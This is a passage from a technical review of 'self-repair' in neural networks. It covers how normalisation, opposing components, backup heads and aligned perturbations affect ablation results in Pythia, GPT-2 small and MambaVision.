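In the intact model, A contributes 3.5 to the logit and B contributes 4.5. Removing A lowers the logit by only 2, because B's unchanged output now contributes 6. In the formula, $S/S'$ is 20/15, so the two terms are +2.67 and −4.67.

The ablation can even raise the logit. If A adds (7, 12) and B adds (9, 0), A's direct effect is still 3.5, but removing A leaves (9, 0) and raises the logit from 8 to 10. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M.

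The final normalisation multiplies nearly all of each logit by the same factor, so it can hide a loss when the effect is measured in logits or probabilities, but not when it is measured in accuracy. Normalisation earlier in the network can have wider effects because it changes the input to the next layers.

Ablating a head that matters usually shortens the residual stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation factor fell for 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. When a head strongly favours the right token, its output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter.

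The share of the repair that comes from normalisation is less certain. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. To get a usable average, they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100%. They note that the figure might instead mean that normalisation makes up for more than the whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens.

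Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Rushing and Nanda's figure. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's full output, while Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons to the values they take on a similar prompt, which may not shorten the residual stream at all.

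### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components in "self-repair" were already counteracting the ablated one, and that removing it merely stops this. The name suggests instead that the network reacts to damage. Suppose one component adds 10 to a logit and a later one, which reads the first one's output, subtracts 7. Zeroing the first component also brings the second one's output to zero, so the logit falls by 3. By Rushing and Nanda's definition there are 7 units of self-repair, although no component has taken over the first one's role.

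The small loss then accurately measures what the pair contributes to the intact model, whereas with a dormant backup it understates the ablated component's contribution. A researcher can tell these cases apart by ablating only the later component, which raises the logit by 7 in this example but changes nothing if that component is a dormant backup.

To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues gave four language models true and false versions of factual statements and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values and described each value $v$ by its dose:

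$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's value on the statement, $a'$ is its value on the opposite version, and $m$ is halfway between them. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. If a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version, zeroing it gives a dose of −2. The ablation then removes the evidence that the statement is true and also supplies stronger evidence of falsehood than the false version does.

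At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions, chosen because the model's weights connect them to words such as "true" and "lie". For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line with the dose, and for 52 of those it rose as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the doses in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that some components switch on only when the signal disappears.

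The straight lines don't fully exclude such components. Each point averages hundreds of statements, so the average could change gradually even if a component switched on at a different dose for each statement. A dormant backup whose output grows in proportion to the loss would also produce a straight line. There is better evidence that the opposition already existed: some of these directions, including one neuron highlighted in each model, worked against the right verdict before any intervention. The study covers one kind of question, answered with one word.

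Neighbouring layers often partly oppose each other in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, typically with a cosine similarity between −0.3 and −0.15. At −0.2, a layer cancels a fifth of the previous layer's contribution if both have the same length. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

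This can't fully explain self-repair, because the backup name movers are in GPT-2 small, and GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern. But Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in that circuit followed their straight-line rule, and the contributions of all seven rose as the signal weakened.

### Whether the response depends on content

Later layers might respond either to the loss of particular information or to any disturbance of the same size. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2 small and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, their method found the backups with an average AUROC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore seem to respond to the loss of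 the name movers in particular.

The match has a weakness, because Gong and colleagues measured the change in output after any compensation had taken place. Removing the name movers changes the output only a little, partly because the backup heads compensate. Random heads with an equally small effect on the output may have changed the residual stream much less.

Kousar and Zia ablated MambaVision's mixers one at a time and compared the results with those of scrambled perturbations of the same length, applied at the same place. Both lowered accuracy only slightly, and by about the same amount. When they ablated all six attention mixers of MambaVision-T together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, 6.96 times the sum of the six separate losses.

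### Why alignment matters

Size alone could produce such a jump if the perturbations point the same way. The length of two perturbations combined depends on the angle between them:

$$\lVert\Delta_1+\Delta_2\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta_1\rVert^2 + \lVert\Delta_2\rVert^2 + 2\,\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2$$

Suppose ablating each of two mixers adds (4, 1, −2, 2), a vector of length 5. Together they add a vector of length 10. If a researcher shuffles the channels independently, the two perturbations might become (1, 2, 4, −2) and (2, −2, 1, 4). These partly cancel, and their sum, (3, 0, 5, 2), has length 6.2. If the researcher uses the same shuffle for both, both become (1, 2, 4, −2), and the combined length is still 10.

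If damage grows with the square of a perturbation's length, six equal perturbations in the same direction do six times as much damage together as the sum of their separate effects, while six perpendicular ones do only as much as the sum. A null that shuffles each block independently may not align the perturbations, so it could miss a large effect of their size. Kousar and Zia ran group nulls with independent shuffles and also with one shuffle shared by all the blocks in a stage, to keep the perturbations aligned.

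The table gives the losses in percentage points for all three sizes of MambaVision. The last two columns show the loss from the whole group divided by the sum of the corresponding single-block losses.

| Mixers removed | Real loss | Null, independent shuffles | Null, shared shuffle | Real loss ÷ sum | Shared null ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, Mamba | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.67 | 1.62 |
| T, attention | 20.6 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 6.96 | 2.52 |
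| S, Mamba | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.04 | 1.87 |
| S, attention | 9.3 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.20 | 2.05 |
| B, Mamba | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.76 | 1.59 |
| B, attention | 9.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 8.44 | 1.39 |

In MambaVision-T, keeping the attention perturbations aligned nearly doubled the damage from the null, so alignment explains part of the jump. But the real ablation did 12.8 points more damage than the aligned null, and in every group the real losses compounded much more than those from the aligned nulls. This is good evidence that the mixers of each type together contribute content that ablating one mixer at a time does not reveal.

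The comparison with the nulls doesn't show whether the mixers are redundant or repair one another's loss. The nulls leave every mixer running, so the mixers can still respond to the disturbance, whereas the real ablation fixes all their outputs. Part of the gap between the ablation and the nulls may therefore come from blocking self-repair. Removing one mixer while holding the others at their intact outputs would help to separate redundancy from repair. As with single blocks, some of the gap could also arise because the ablation disturbs sensitive directions, rather than because it removes content.

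A similar pattern appeared inside the Mamba mixers, which use each token's content to set how much they write into their running state and how much they read from it. Kousar and Zia replaced these settings with averages. The model lost at most 0.23 points when they did this in a single mixer, but 1.14 when they did it in all six together, or 1.54 times the sum of the separate losses. They checked that the method could detect a large effect by applying it to a small Mamba language model that had to copy random sequences. Replacing either the write or the read settings with averages reduced its copying accuracy from 19% to zero.

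### Pairs of blocks

Kousar and Zia also ablated all 66 possible pairs of mixers in MambaVision-T. For nine pairs, ablating both mixers together did significantly more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Six of these were pairs of attention mixers and three were pairs of Mamba mixers. None of the 36 pairs with one mixer of each type showed the effect.

For the four strongest pairs, they repeated the test with size-matched nulls. With independent shuffles, the nulls showed almost no extra damage, which would suggest that the compounding came from lost content. But the nulls reproduced most of the compounding when the two shuffles were the same. Only the first two attention mixers of stage 2, L2B4 and L2B5, compounded significantly more than their shared-shuffle null. Removing both caused a loss 2.16 points larger than the sum of their separate losses, and this excess was 0.84 points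 more than the null produced. The other three pairs differed from their nulls by less than 0.1 points.

Kousar and Zia conclude that the natural unit of study in this network is a group of blocks of the same type. Their group results support testing several blocks together, but they give weaker support for grouping them by type, because blocks of the same type also sit together in each stage. Seven of the nine compounding pairs were direct neighbours, so proximity may explain the effect instead. The only evidence against this is that the two neighbouring pairs of different types showed no significant effect, but each includes a Mamba mixer whose removal does little damage by itself.

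For the same reason, the difference between 20.6 points for attention and 3.9 for Mamba may come from the mixers' positions rather than their type. Testing this would require networks that place the mixers in a different order.
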